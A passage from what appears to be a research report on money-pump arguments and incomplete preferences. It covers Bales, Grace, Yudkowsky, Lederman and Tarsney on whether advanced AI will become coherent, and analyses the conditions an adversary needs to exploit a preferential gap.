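Bales calls these arguments "handwavey", along with another about intelligence. Humans violate the axioms of expected utility theory, while many other animals come close to satisfying them. A more intelligent agent can notice more differences between situations and have more detailed preferences about them, which creates more opportunities for inconsistency. If so, making AI systems more intelligent might make them more exploitable. Bales doesn't regard this as settled, but it is a reason not to assume that more intelligent agents are always more consistent.

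### A pressure towards coherence

Bales rejects Avoidance but still expects AGI to be closer to unexploitable than it would have been without the pressure, especially in common situations and where exploitation is a serious risk. For example, it might resist the kinds of exploitation humans are capable of but remain open to other kinds.

Bales also doesn't reject the money-pump argument for completeness. He says in a footnote that he suspects it succeeds for his purpose of modelling how AGI behaves, but he doesn't argue for this in detail. He contrasts this purpose with Thornley's interest in whether AGI will actually decide by maximising expected utility. The distinction matters because an agent that follows one undominated plan can look as if it has a single utility function even if its preferences have gaps. Bales's doubts about Avoidance don't depend on whether the money-pump argument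 succeeds. Even if incomplete preferences are always formally vulnerable, he can say that some aren't worth fixing.

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, suggests three ways an argument about consistency could affect an actual AI system. The system may have an incentive to correct itself, its designers may have an incentive to correct it, or coherent systems may outcompete incoherent ones. None of these requires anyone to think about theorems, because people and systems can respond directly to the waste that incoherence causes.

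One of her examples is an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. It now pays $6 a week, and its user can't attend the morning classes, which were the only extra benefit. If the assistant would rather its user had the money, it has a reason to change how it makes these decisions, and its designers and users would have a similar reason to change it.

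In another example, Grace imagines a creature that is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls. Raising the price slightly within that range creates no preference, so the creature has what this debate calls a preferential gap. She expects pressure towards coherence to leave it with a single price, such as twelve.

The creature would gain something from changing. If it buys a red ball for fifteen blue balls and later sells it for ten, it loses five blue balls. But it could avoid this loss by remembering what it paid, just as the egg's owner can avoid a loss by remembering the egg. So pressure to stop wasting resources does not always push an agent to complete its preferences. Whether the creature starts remembering prices or completes its preferences depends on which is easier and on what other losses the gap in its preferences causes.

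Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. She notes that hundreds of thousands of years have not made humans coherent, and gives the Allais paradox as an example. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* describes a version in which most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but most prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. The second pair is a 10% chance of playing the first, so the two preferences together violate independence.

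Someone with both preferences might pay a penny to switch to the 9% gamble. If they then learned that they had reached the choice between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, they would pay another penny to switch back. This mistake is common, even though it is easy to demonstrate and clearly costs money. This supports Grace's caution about assuming that an incentive will have its full effect. She adds that humans may be a poor guide to AI, since the strength of the pressure depends on how hard it is for a system to change itself. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) reaches a similarly modest conclusion, that advanced AI will face "non-zero pressure" to become more coherent.

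### Coherent to whom?

In his Arbital article, Yudkowsky makes a stronger prediction but limits it to what humans can foresee. His example of a cycle is a traveller who spends $150 on taxis between three cities and ends up back at the start. He expects any strong and general improvement process to remove behaviour like this, because the process can detect the waste without relying on any theory of rationality.

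He accepts that no agent with limited computing power can be perfectly coherent. For example, an agent might think a theorem is unlikely, then assign a higher probability to the theorem and a lemma together, because thinking of the lemma revealed a way to prove the theorem. This is incoherent because a statement can't be less probable than that statement combined with another. An observer tracking the agent's estimates over time could point this out, even though the agent may never have held both estimates at once.

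He predicts instead that humans won't be able to identify any large incoherence in a sufficiently optimised agent in advance. This only requires the agent to look coherent to observers less capable than itself. If humans can work out that the agent will make a certain mistake, the agent can work it out too, and if the mistake is serious enough for humans to care about, it is worth removing.

Yudkowsky describes a possible exception, in which some incoherences do so little harm that removing them isn't worth even a tiny amount of computation. Humans might be able to predict these incoherences, but nobody could use them to make the agent waste resources or accept an outcome it likes less than another it could have had.

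A preferential gap might fit this exception if the agent follows a good enough choice rule. The agent's designers may know about the gap because they trained the agent to have it, but that doesn't let them make the agent lose anything. Wentworth and Lorell would answer that the gap still makes an agent miss gains when it can't foresee its trades. The relative version therefore leaves the earlier dispute about completion open, because it implies that harmful gaps will disappear if humans can foresee them but doesn't establish whether a particular gap is harmful.

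The prediction also depends on who is observing. An agent that looks coherent to humans might have weaknesses that another AI system could find. These weaknesses hardly matter for predicting the agent's behaviour from a human point of view, but they matter more to the agent if it trades with other AI systems.

Yudkowsky also allows that some designs may escape the argument, and that a system could be powerful without having gone through the kind of optimisation he describes. He says it might be possible to build an incoherent agent deliberately, but difficult, because training and the agent's own attempts to improve itself could both remove the incoherence. He warns developers not to rely on an advanced agent becoming coherent for safety.

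### The search for real cases

If money pumps were a serious danger, one might expect to find people running them. *Real-world examples of money-pumping?*, an online forum thread, describes a months-long search that found no convincing case, even though people demonstrably have intransitive preferences. Possible explanations include that pumps are hard to set up, that the profits are too small to be worthwhile, and that people notice when someone is trying to exploit them.

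Other users suggested cases, but most of them had another explanation:

- Habitual gamblers keep paying to play, but they may be buying excitement.
- People replace clothes as styles change, even if an old style later returns. But they may want to be in fashion, whatever the fashion is.
- A bookseller bought a book from a shop and sold it back the next day for about fifteen times the price. This was possible because he knew its value better than the shop did.
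- A player of an online game traded away a weapon through a chain of deals and eventually bought the same weapon back, with much less money. But the player only realised after some of the deals that they had been bad ones.

The last case seems to involve mistakes about what the trades were worth, although it looks the most like a money pump. The bookseller's case would fail Rabinowicz's test because the exploiter knew more than the victim.

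This search is difficult because almost any apparent pump has an innocent description. Bales imagines an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent may simply want a banana at one time, a carrot at the next and an apple after that, even though the trades look like a cycle. Grace makes the same point with a traveller who buys a ticket to Paris and another ticket home. The traveller wanted to visit Paris, so the airline hasn't exploited them.

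Observers therefore need to know what an agent wants, as well as what it trades. Grace uses this point to answer Shah's argument that any behaviour is consistent with maximising some utility function. She agrees, but says an agent whose actual motives conflict still has a reason to change, even if an outsider can invent a utility function that fits its behaviour. The same ambiguity weakens the evidence that real money pumps are rare. There may be few clear examples because people explain them away.

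One contributor to the thread suggested that money pumps are usually short-lived, because victims change their preferences when they notice a loss. An exploiter would have to use time and computing power to find an inconsistency that might work only a few times. A powerful AI system could perhaps find inconsistencies faster than people could correct them. But the contributor noted that it might also have better ways to gain an advantage, which is close to Bales's point about other forms of exploitation.

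Philosophers had already asked whether an exploiter could always find the goods that a pump requires. Hansson's "Money-Pumps, Self-Torturers and the Demons of Real Life" (1993) objected to an extended money pump that Schumm had proposed in 1987. Pumps of this kind target preferences that violate transitivity without forming a cycle, so they need additional options to produce a loss. Mongin (2018) objects to a later version by Gustafsson, which uses lotteries, on what he says are essentially the same grounds as Hansson's. An exploiter can't choose the probabilities of events at will, and for some sets of preferences the necessary lotteries don't exist. Mongin concludes that Gustafsson's argument is valid but applies to fewer cases than it first appears to.

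This objection is weaker against the single-souring pump. The dealer may have trouble finding an owner with the right preferences, but after that needs only the album and a one-dollar fee.

### Adversaries, copies and changed surroundings

Bales's cost-benefit argument is weakest when someone is looking for flaws in the agent's preferences. If trades arrive by chance, the agent can reasonably concentrate on the sequences it meets most often, but an adversary may choose a rare sequence because the agent isn't prepared for it. Bales acknowledges that an adversary could target any exploitable preference, which seems to support requiring full immunity. He replies that this matters only if the adversary can find the flaw and has no easier way to take advantage of the agent.

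Finding the flaw may be easier with AI systems than with people. Bales mentions that an adversary might gain access to an AGI's source code, but leaves open how much this would change his argument. Someone with a working copy of a system could test thousands of offers on it in private, then present the successful ones to the original. A person usually has more warning, because an exploiter has to experiment on the same person they hope to exploit.

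Copies also make a flaw worth more to an exploiter. Suppose finding a money pump costs $1,000 and each use earns a dollar. Searching for it would be foolish if it could be used only once on one agent, but worthwhile if ten thousand copies of the agent had the same preferences. Each copy would lose only a dollar, so a developer who considered one copy at a time might see no reason to fix the flaw. But one correction could protect every copy, which lowers the developer's cost per copy. Large numbers of copies therefore strengthen the practical case for fixing a flaw, though they don't show that every possible flaw needs fixing.

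A judgement that an agent is safe in practice can also go out of date. Bales suggests that training might produce systems that behave coherently in situations like those they were trained on. If people later use such a system in a different market, its remaining weaknesses may begin to matter. Likewise, the board in his example might manage well for years, then face a greater risk of exploitation once someone who understands its cycle gains control of the agenda, even though the directors' preferences haven't changed.

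Formal immunity has an advantage here because it doesn't depend on who is trading. Without immunity, the agent or the people responsible for it must keep checking whether conditions have changed. Relying on these checks is sensible when losses are small and visible, because the agent can start correcting its preferences after the first few, but not when the first loss could be ruinous or nobody would notice it. Bales's comparison should include the effort of monitoring along with the drawbacks of immunity that he lists.

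### A standard of rationality or a rule for effort?

None of this shows that likely exploitation is the right standard for judging whether preferences are rational. Suppose the egg's owner lives in a village where nobody trades, and then a clever dealer moves in. If likely exploitation were the standard, the dealer's arrival could make the owner's preferences irrational even though they hadn't changed. Gustafsson's rejection of rational luck rules out this result.

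Levy's *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* discusses the related, longstanding objection that people can avoid the threat of exploitation without removing the underlying irrationality. Mr. S. could keep his money by refusing to do business with the department head or anyone else, but he would still have cyclic preferences. If those preferences are irrational, they remain so when he refuses to trade.

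An agent may also be exploitable without being irrational. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Rabinowicz questions whether exploitability must prove irrationality. He compares cyclic preferences with violations of Reflection, a principle that requires people's present beliefs to agree with the beliefs they expect to have later. Suppose someone knows that after several drinks they will be overconfident about their driving. They violate Reflection if they don't share that confidence now, and a bookie could profit by betting with them before and after the drinks. Yet it would be foolish to adopt the drunken belief in advance.

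Rabinowicz also suggests that rationality applies to each action separately and doesn't require an agent to keep to an earlier plan. On that view, a sequence of choices can turn out badly without any single choice being irrational. This conflicts with Gustafsson's Principle of Rational Decomposition if the whole sequence counts as irrational, but not if it is merely unfortunate.

The practical test is more convincing as a rule for deciding where to direct effort. A person may reasonably leave a weak lock on a garden shed with nothing valuable in it, without thinking the lock is good. Similarly, an agent may reasonably leave an inconsistency in its preferences if it would lose more by removing the inconsistency than it is ever likely to lose by keeping it. The decision to leave the inconsistency can be rational even if the preferences are not. Bales needs only this for his argument, because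 he is trying to predict what AGI will be like and says that his interest is not in rationality.

Hansson's work on the effort of comparing options comes closer to making effort part of the standard itself. If preferences exist to guide choices, and comparing options takes effort, then an agent that has found an acceptable option may have no reason to rank the rest, which would leave its preferences incomplete. This account fits gaps that come from limited time or attention, some of which would close if the agent thought for longer. It fits the egg and the album less well, since the owner may have compared them carefully and still have no preference.

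The practical test also has different consequences for preference cycles and gaps. If a cycle is inconsistent before anyone trades, the agent still has a fault when exploitation is unlikely, even if it doesn't need to repair it. Critics have a harder time saying what is wrong with a gap apart from the losses it might permit. If those losses are unlikely and the agent has no other reason to complete its preferences, the gap may not be a fault at all.

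## The case for judging preferences without reference to exploitation

An agent may have reasons to rank two options, or to leave them unranked, that have nothing to do with exploitation. Some philosophers therefore deny that the possibility or likelihood of a loss settles whether preferences should be complete. Some of them hold that a ranking needs support from the agent's values and evidence, which favours leaving some options unranked. Others have found arguments against incomplete preferences that don't involve anyone trading with the agent.

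### Absurd preferences that pass

A collector could value objects by the number of letters in their names, and a dollar at a tenth of a letter. This collector would prefer an album to an egg and a paperclip to an album. These preferences satisfy all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, so no money pump works on the collector. Another collector, who can't decide between the egg and the album, has more sensible preferences but is vulnerable to the single-souring pump.

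Defenders of money-pump arguments can accept this example, because the claim that exploitable preferences are irrational doesn't imply that all unexploitable ones are rational. But the example shows that an agent achieves little merely by becoming unexploitable, since it could do so by counting letters.

Rohin Shah took the point further in an argument about AI. For any agent, we can write down what it would do in every situation and define a utility function over whole histories that assigns 1 to a history if the agent acts in it exactly as written, and 0 otherwise. The agent maximises this function, whatever it does. Grace illustrates the point with a creature that only twitches. An owner who swaps the egg for the album, then gives up the album and a dollar to get the egg back, also got exactly what they wanted if their utility function gives the highest value to making those two swaps.

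A function over histories can assign a high value to taking the egg on Monday and the album on Tuesday. This is consistent with the earlier result that no single function can represent a preferential gap, because that result was about functions over objects, which must give the egg the same number on both days.

Shah argued against inferring goals from coherence. An online reply, *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, gives his argument two premises: all behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. It follows that maximising some utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. The reply accepts this as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour.

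Restricting the function, for example to what the agent owns at the end of the day, gives the exploitation test more content. The restriction may be reasonable. If developers reward a trading system for its profit at the end of the year, trading in circles will lower its reward, and training will tend to remove the habit. But here the developers' choice of reward rules out the circles. Without some such restriction, nobody can say that the owner lost anything, and the restriction has to come from outside the money pump.

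### Whether a ranking needs a reason

In *Winning isn't enough* (2024), DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, who work on AI safety, argue that avoiding losses leaves most questions about rational belief and choice open. They agree that nobody should follow a plan they are certain is worse than another. But they point out that an agent can meet this standard while using sets of probability distributions and Petersen's Dynamic Strong Maximality. An observer might be able to model the agent's choices with a single probability distribution, but that distribution may have nothing to do with what the agent believes.

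Their main concern is with beliefs, which can leave an agent's preferences incomplete even when its values are definite. Suppose a charity can fund a proven programme that will save four lives, or an untested one that will save ten if it works and none if it doesn't. If the evidence supports any probability of success from 0.2 to 0.6, the untested programme saves between two and six lives in expectation, so the charity can't rank the two. Adopting a probability of 0.45 would favour the untested programme, but nothing in the evidence supports 0.45 over 0.35, which would favour the proven one.

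DiGiovanni and Clifton prefer to suspend judgement in such cases. One objection is that people who use precise probabilities have a good record of forecasting. They answer that past success is evidence about a new problem only if similar mechanisms are at work in both, and that we need some further reason to believe they are. The objection is weakest for the decisions that interest them most, those about the long-run future, because nobody has observed the final results of such decisions and there may be no second attempt.

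Brian Hedden holds that a person at one moment and the same person later are separate decision-makers. On this view, the later self has no duty to protect the earlier one from a sure loss, so if two swaps are each reasonable but together cause such a loss, neither decision-maker has made a mistake.

Some gaps in the evidence matter less once the agent compares whole plans. Suppose the charity can read a free report on whether the untested programme works, and such reports are right four times in five. It could fund the untested programme if the report is favourable and the proven one otherwise. This plan saves about 4.3 lives in expectation if the probability of success is 0.2, and about 6.6 if it is 0.6. At every probability in the range, it does better than always funding the proven programme or always funding the untested one. So an agent with no reason to prefer either of two acts may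 still have a good reason to prefer a third plan to both.

A gap that comes from the agent's values, like the one between the egg and the album, is harder to close in this way. Ruth Chang describes such options as "on a par", which she regards as a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equally good, and she argues that they are still comparable. Her argument, adapted to this case, is that we could make the egg slightly worse again and again until it was a chipped plastic toy. The album is clearly better than the toy, so they are comparable. If no single small change could make comparable things incomparable, the album must also be comparable with the original egg. A critic could reply that many small changes can add up to a difference in kind. Either way, an owner whose preferences reflect parity has a preferential gap, because it regards neither object as at least as good as the other.

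If the two really are on a par and an owner comes to prefer the egg in order to protect herself against dealers, nothing about the egg supports that preference. This is a little like believing that it will rain because someone has promised you money for believing it. The money makes the belief useful, but it isn't evidence of rain.

### What an arbitrary ranking costs

The obvious reply is that an arbitrary ranking may have no downside. Drivers have no deep reason to keep to the left rather than the right, but they gain a great deal by settling on one side. Similarly, as Thornley conceded, the owner could adopt a single weighting of its two functions without making any choice that it now disprefers.

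However, a ranking adopted to settle one choice also settles others. Suppose the owner adopts the mercenary function, which gives the egg 10, the album 6 and each dollar 0.1. It will now pay up to $39 to exchange the album for the egg. The sentimental function gives the album 8, but gives the egg after a $39 payment only 1.1. The owner hasn't lost anything by its original preferences, because the two functions still disagree about the exchange. But it now pays a large sum for an egg that it had no reason to prefer to the album.

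*Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025) suggests how an agent could get the benefit of a complete ranking without having one. It divides the theory of rational choice into a theory of preference and a theory of "implementation", which concerns how an agent acts on preferences that leave some choices open. A person can act on incomplete preferences by sticking to what they already have, or by making an arbitrary choice and staying consistent with it. On this account, some habits that look irrational, such as honouring sunk costs, may be sensible ways of handling gaps in preferences.

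This weakens the reply, because an owner that can protect itself with a consistent policy doesn't need to invent a preference. It also makes the argument from reasons less important in practice, because a policy the owner always follows can look much like a ranking.

### Two boxes and a dollar

Caspar Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010) raises a problem for preferential gaps that involves no series of trades. In a version with the egg and the album, someone tosses a fair coin out of the owner's sight to decide which object goes in which of two closed boxes, then adds a dollar to the left box. The owner may take one box.

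| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left box | egg plus a dollar | album plus a dollar |
| Right box | album | egg |
| Right box if the coin's faces were exchanged | egg | album |

Taking the left box seems the obvious choice, because either box gives an even chance of each object and the left one also contains a dollar. The last row supports this choice. Since the coin is fair, swapping its faces doesn't change the value of the right box. After the swap, the left box contains the same object as the right box plus a dollar, however the coin lands. Both of the owner's functions also favor the left box, which has an expected value of 8.1 on the mercenary function and 6.6 on the sentimental one, against 8 and 6.5 for the right box.

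The answer is different if we compare the boxes separately for each way the coin could have landed. If it landed heads, the left box holds the egg plus a dollar and the right box holds the album, and the owner has no preference between those. If it landed tails, the left box holds the album plus a dollar and the right box holds the egg, and again the owner has no preference. The owner therefore knows that it would not prefer the left box if it could see inside both, so it is hard to say why the owner must prefer that box before looking.

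The left box is supported by a view Hare calls Prospectism, which permits an option only if it has the highest expected utility on at least one way of completing the agent's preferences. Here the left box has the highest expected utility on every completion. The rival view, Deferentialism, allows the owner to take either box. A review of Hare's book *The Limits of Kindness* explains Deferentialism as deference to one's better-informed self. Suppose a rescuer has no preference between saving one person in three hours and a different person in two and a half. If the rescuer doesn't know which person is in which place, Deferentialism still allows them to have no preference, because they would have none if they knew all the facts.

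Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2014) argue in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that decision theory should advise such agents because they are everywhere in ordinary life. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) say in *Share the Sugar* that Bales and colleagues also accept a principle that allows either box. Tarsney and colleagues themselves favor the left box, because of stochastic dominance. This principle says that one lottery is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching any given level of value, and a higher chance of reaching some level. It is compatible with a wide range of attitudes to risk, so having to reject it would be a strong reason against keeping Deferentialism.

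The two ways of comparing the boxes never conflict for someone with complete preferences. If they didn't prefer the left box's contents on either heads or tails, they would like the right box's contents at least as much in both cases, so the left box could not offer better chances. The conflict therefore arises only from gaps in preferences. But it is a mild objection to gaps, because an agent can keep them and still take the left box.

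Martin Peterson objected in 2015 that prospectism is open to a weak money pump, in which the rule permits a loss without requiring one. In *Ensemble Prospectism* (2016), Kaivanto proposes a version that considers all coherent completions of the agent's preferences together, and argues that it avoids Peterson's pump.

### Apples, oranges and Negative Dominance

Taking the left box doesn't remove every difficulty. Lederman (2023) shows in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* that even a weaker principle than the one behind Deferentialism causes difficulties. Under this principle, Negative Dominance, an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. The two outcomes needn't come from the same coin toss result. Preferring the left box satisfies this principle, because the owner prefers the egg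 plus a dollar to the plain egg that the right box might contain.

Lederman's central example is a consumer who likes both apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. It has no preference between keeping its present stock and trading two oranges for four apples, or between keeping its stock and trading two apples for four oranges. Someone offers to toss a fair coin to decide between the two trades. On average, the consumer would gain one apple and one orange, which it would like. This suggests that it should prefer the gamble to its present stock. But it will get one trade or the other, never the average, and it doesn't prefer either trade to what it has. Negative Dominance therefore implies that it doesn't prefer the gamble.

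The consumer could escape by refusing to judge gambles by their averages. Lederman's main result largely blocks this escape by deriving the preference for the gamble from three weaker assumptions. The first is Independence, the axiom that what two lotteries share makes no difference to how they compare. The second is that gaining an apple or an orange is always an improvement. The third applies averages only to gambles in which the amount of one fruit stays fixed, so that a fair coin toss to win or lose four apples is exactly as good as no change. The table lists each result as a change in apples followed by a change in oranges.

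| Stage | Possible results | Compared with no change |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (4, 0), (-4, 0), (0, 4), (0, -4), each with probability 1/4 | equally good |
| Add fruit to two results | (4, 0), (-4, 4), (0, 4), (4, -4), each with probability 1/4 | better |
| Regroup | (4, -2), (-2, 4), each with probability 1/2 | better |

The argument runs as follows:

1. A fair toss for four apples is as good as no change, and so is a fair toss for four oranges. By Independence, an even chance of playing either toss is also as good as no change.
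2. Adding four oranges to the result that loses four apples makes it better, and so does adding four apples to the result that loses four oranges. By Independence, the whole lottery is now better than no change.
3. Two of the four results now bring four oranges. One leaves the apples unchanged and the other loses four, so together they are as good as gaining four oranges and losing two apples. The other two results are likewise as good as gaining four apples and losing two oranges.
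4. By Independence, the lottery is therefore as good as an even chance of the two original trades. The consumer must prefer that gamble to its present stock, although it doesn't prefer either trade. This contradicts Negative Dominance.

Lederman shows that a similar argument works for a consumer that dislikes risk or values extra apples less as it gets more of them, provided that each gamble in a single fruit is exactly as good as some fixed amount of that fruit. But the proof requires the consumer to have gaps in its preferences in both directions. A consumer that couldn't rank four apples against two oranges, but was happy to give up two apples for four oranges, would prefer one of the gamble's outcomes to its present stock, so there would be no contradiction.

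The egg's owner faces the same conflict. In the earlier example of the sculpture, both functions rank a coin toss between the egg and the album above the sculpture, although the owner prefers neither object to the sculpture. An owner who follows these functions therefore violates Negative Dominance, as does anyone who uses Thornley's Caprice Rule with expected utilities.

### Giving up Independence

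An agent with gaps in its preferences who accepts the other assumptions must give up either Negative Dominance or Independence. Lederman explores giving up Independence and proves that a theory that does so is consistent. The theory uses averages to value a gamble only if the agent can compare all the gamble's outcomes with each other. The consumer can then prefer an even chance of gaining four of each fruit or losing two of each, without preferring the gamble between the two trades, even though both gambles have the same average.

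Strangely, the theory treats a fair toss for apples and a fair toss for oranges as each equal to no change, but not an even chance of playing one or the other. People who reject Independence usually cite cases like the Allais paradox, in which a guaranteed gain seems to be worth more than Independence allows. Lederman doesn't see how that explanation could apply here, and leaves open whether a single idea could justify the theory.

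Gustafsson's money-pump argument for Independence doesn't threaten this theory, because it assumes complete preferences.

One might instead question the assumption that more of a good thing is always better. Lederman discusses an example of Chang's in which someone adds a murder-mystery epilogue to *Pride and Prejudice*. The epilogue might have literary merit and still make the novel worse by upsetting its balance. Treating balance as a further good doesn't rescue the proof, because one can't vary balance while holding everything else fixed. This is a serious reply for novels and perhaps for lives, but it has little force for goods such as apples and oranges.

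### Two people and two careers

Tarsney and colleagues extend the argument from one agent's preferences to what is better for several people. Their example is Patricia, who could become an artist or a banker. Neither life seems better for her, and a $1,000 raise in one of them wouldn't change that. Now suppose two people face these careers, and a fair coin decides who gets which.

| Lottery | Heads | Tails |
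|---|---|---|
| First | one artist, one banker | the same careers, with the people exchanged |
| Second | two artists, each with a small rise | two bankers |

The second lottery seems better for both people. Both lotteries give each person an even chance of either career, but an artist earns more in the second. Tarsney and colleagues call the principle behind this judgement Personal Good. Roughly, a lottery is better overall if it gives some people better chances and nobody worse ones, without changing anyone's chance of existing.

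However, no outcome of the second lottery is better than any outcome of the first. Replacing one banker with an artist, or the artist with a banker, is neither an improvement nor a loss, even if both artists get a small rise. So Negative Dominance implies that the second lottery is not better. The two principles therefore conflict, even without assuming Independence or averaging the values of incomparable outcomes.

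Tarsney and colleagues present this as an argument against incomparable value in general. It also works if existing and never existing replace the two careers, so it is a problem for some views in population ethics. They also show that if all outcomes are comparable, Personal Good and a few further assumptions imply that a large class of lotteries is comparable too.

As a claim about an agent's preferences, the argument applies only to an agent who cares about other people and wants whatever is better overall. It doesn't apply to an owner who cares only about its own egg and album, because there is no second person whose chances the owner must respect.

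### What defenders of gaps can give up

One reply is to reject Personal Good, as people who care about equality may already do. Suppose that one lottery gives two people the same good life on heads and the same poor life on tails. Another gives a slightly improved version of the good life to the first person on heads and to the second on tails, while the other person gets the poor life. Personal Good favours the second lottery, although it guarantees inequality. But this objection has nothing to do with gaps. Tarsney and colleagues add that one can usually adjust their example so that the lottery that is better for each person is also at least as equal.

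They think it is more natural for defenders of gaps to reject Negative Dominance. A weaker principle may explain why it seemed plausible. This principle says that one lottery is better than another only if, on every acceptable way of completing the ranking, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. The outcomes can differ from one completion to another. In the fruit example, if an orange is worth less than two apples, getting four apples for two oranges is a gain. If it is worth more than half an apple, getting four oranges for two apples is a gain. At least one of these conditions holds whatever positive values apples and oranges have, so the consumer can be sure that one of the trades would be an improvement, even though no fact or value settles which.

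This reply suits an agent whose preference gap reflects indecision between several complete rankings, such as those given by the mercenary and sentimental functions. Tarsney and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that the weaker principle is compatible with their other assumptions when there are finitely many outcomes.

They also describe a case that casts doubt on treating either original principle as a universal law. A lottery has infinitely many possible outcomes. In the first, one person has a bad life. In the second, one person has a good life and two have bad ones. In the third, three have good lives and four have bad ones, and so on. With suitable probabilities, everyone who might exist has a two-thirds chance of a good life if they do exist, but bad lives always outnumber good ones by one. Swapping the good and bad lives gives a lottery that is worse for each person but certain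 to contain more good lives than bad. If each good life counts as much as each bad one, Personal Good ranks the original lottery higher and Negative Dominance rules out that ranking, even though there are no gaps.

Another reply is that the value of two lives may be more basic than the value of lotteries over them. If so, rules about lotteries should fit the facts about the lives. It would be odd if rules about coin tosses could prove that a career in art is better or worse for Patricia than one in banking. Infinite cases give this reply some further support. Tarsney and colleagues cite results showing that, under fairly weak assumptions, any complete ranking of certain infinite outcomes has no finite description, so no finite agent could represent it.

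The egg's owner can reasonably reject Negative Dominance, since the owner has already accepted that it should take the left box. Defenders of Deferentialism cannot, because they allow the owner to take either box on the grounds that it would prefer neither after looking inside, and the same reasoning commits them to Negative Dominance. To keep their preference gaps, they would have to give up the idea that a lottery is better if it offers better chances to each person.

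## What an adversary needs to exploit a preferential gap

Whatever other reasons there are for ranking options, an agent with a gap in its preferences may want to know how easily someone could profit from it. Because a gap permits losing trades without requiring them, arranging the right offers isn't enough, and the adversary also depends on how the agent chooses. Five conditions must hold together:

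1. The adversary finds two goods that the agent can't rank, and learns roughly how much money would settle the choice.
2. The adversary controls goods on both sides of the gap.
3. The adversary can make several offers in sequence, and the agent keeps answering them.
4. The adversary gains from the agent's loss, by more than it costs to make the offers.
5. The agent accepts trades between options it can't rank, and ignores the trades it has already made.

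### Finding the gap

A model invented for this report makes these conditions easier to examine. An agent owns one of two goods, A or B, along with some cash. Between two options with the same good, it prefers the one with more cash. If one option has A and the other has B, it prefers the one with more cash when the amounts differ by at least $5, and otherwise can't rank them. Two utility functions together represent these preferences. In one, A is worth $5 more than B, and in the other, B is worth $5 more than A.

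Suppose the agent holds A with $0. An adversary can offer it B with $0, then B with $1, B with $2 and so on. An agent indifferent between A and B would always accept B with $1, but this agent has no preference between what it holds and the offer until the offer reaches B with $5.

An adversary can measure the gap by offering swaps in both directions. An agent with complete preferences that values B at $3 more than A will pay up to $3 to move from A to B and will want at least $3 to move back, so the two sums cancel out. For the agent in the model, the sums depend on how it handles trades it can't rank. If it refuses them, it demands $5 to move in either direction, so the adversary can't profit. If it accepts them, it will pay almost $5 to move in either direction, so every round trip can cost it nearly $10.

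Random choice makes the gap harder to measure. If the agent tosses a fair coin whenever it can't rank a trade, a single acceptance doesn't show that it prefers the offer. It would accept seven such offers in a row less than 1% of the time, so an adversary might want seven acceptances before concluding that adding a sum of money had made the agent prefer the offer. One acceptance would be enough with a predictable agent. If the agent accepted unranked trades only one time in a hundred, the adversary would have to make 459 offers for a 99% chance of seeing even one accepted, which would show that the agent doesn't always refuse them. But an agent that accepts unranked trades so rarely also seldom makes the losing ones.

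An adversary can exploit a preferential gap without knowing its exact width. If the agent pays a dollar to swap A for B, then another dollar to swap B back for A, the adversary has found a gap and already earned $2. If the agent tosses a coin to decide on each offer, this takes four offers on average.

Tests can also leave the adversary worse off. Suppose the agent follows Thornley's policy of never choosing an option if it strictly prefers one it has already turned down. If it accepts B with $2 during a test, the adversary has paid out $2, and the agent will not later take back A with less than $0.

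An adversary may learn about the gap from past purchases, without making test offers. *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024) describes how to use a consumer's purchases and the prices at the time to calculate the most profitable trading strategy against that consumer and how much money it would extract. A set of purchases is free of money pumps exactly when there is some well-behaved utility function for which every purchase maximizes utility minus price.

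Suppose an agent with a preferential gap between A and B makes two purchases on different days, choosing A when A costs $4 more and B when B costs $4 more. Its preferences permit both choices, but no fixed dollar values for A and B explain them, because A would have to be worth at least $4 more than B and B at least $4 more than A. Someone who could trade with the agent on both sets of terms would make $8 by swapping one item for the other and back again. But an adversary can't tell from the purchases whether they resulted from a gap, a change of taste or a mistake, so it can't be sure that the agent would make the same choices again.

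### Goods, timing and profit

The adversary needs only one B to start, because the agent gives up its A in exchange and the adversary can offer that A back in the next trade. But the goods must last through both trades. If the agent can't rank fish against cheese and has already eaten the fish, the adversary can't offer it back.

It also matters whether anyone else sells the same goods. Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, compares two mistaken buyers. One values an apple at $10 million because they think eating it will save their life, but they pay only the market price because every seller charges everyone the same. The other thinks that only apples from Laibson's own farm will save their life. Laibson is the only seller of those apples, so the belief will cost the buyer a great deal if he knows about it. Many goods that people find hard to rank have only one possible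 seller. For example, a dealer who finds the only copy of someone's lost wedding album has no competition when selling it back to them.

The adversary's control over timing matters more when the agent has preferential gaps than when its preferences are cyclic. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) describes a pump that works on cyclic preferences even if the agent looks ahead. An agent with a gap can protect itself with the Caprice Rule if it knows the offers in advance, so the adversary does better by keeping later offers secret, unless the agent follows Gustafsson's precaution rule. Thornley's policy still prevents exploitation in this model when later offers are secret, because the agent only needs to remember what it has given up and can always keep what it has.

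The adversary must also gain from the agent's loss. If the second swap returns the egg with a scratch on it, the owner is worse off but the dealer is no richer, so only someone who wanted to harm the owner would bother. When the loss is in cash, the width of the gap limits the profit. In the model, the agent never pays as much as $5 for a swap, so an adversary who spends $5 arranging each one can't make money.

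The gap between the egg and the album is wider. With the mercenary and sentimental functions used earlier, the owner's preferences permit it to pay $29 to trade the egg for the album, then $39 to trade back. It would end up with the same egg and $68 less. Even so, as Bales pointed out, an adversary might find it easier to take advantage of the owner in another way.

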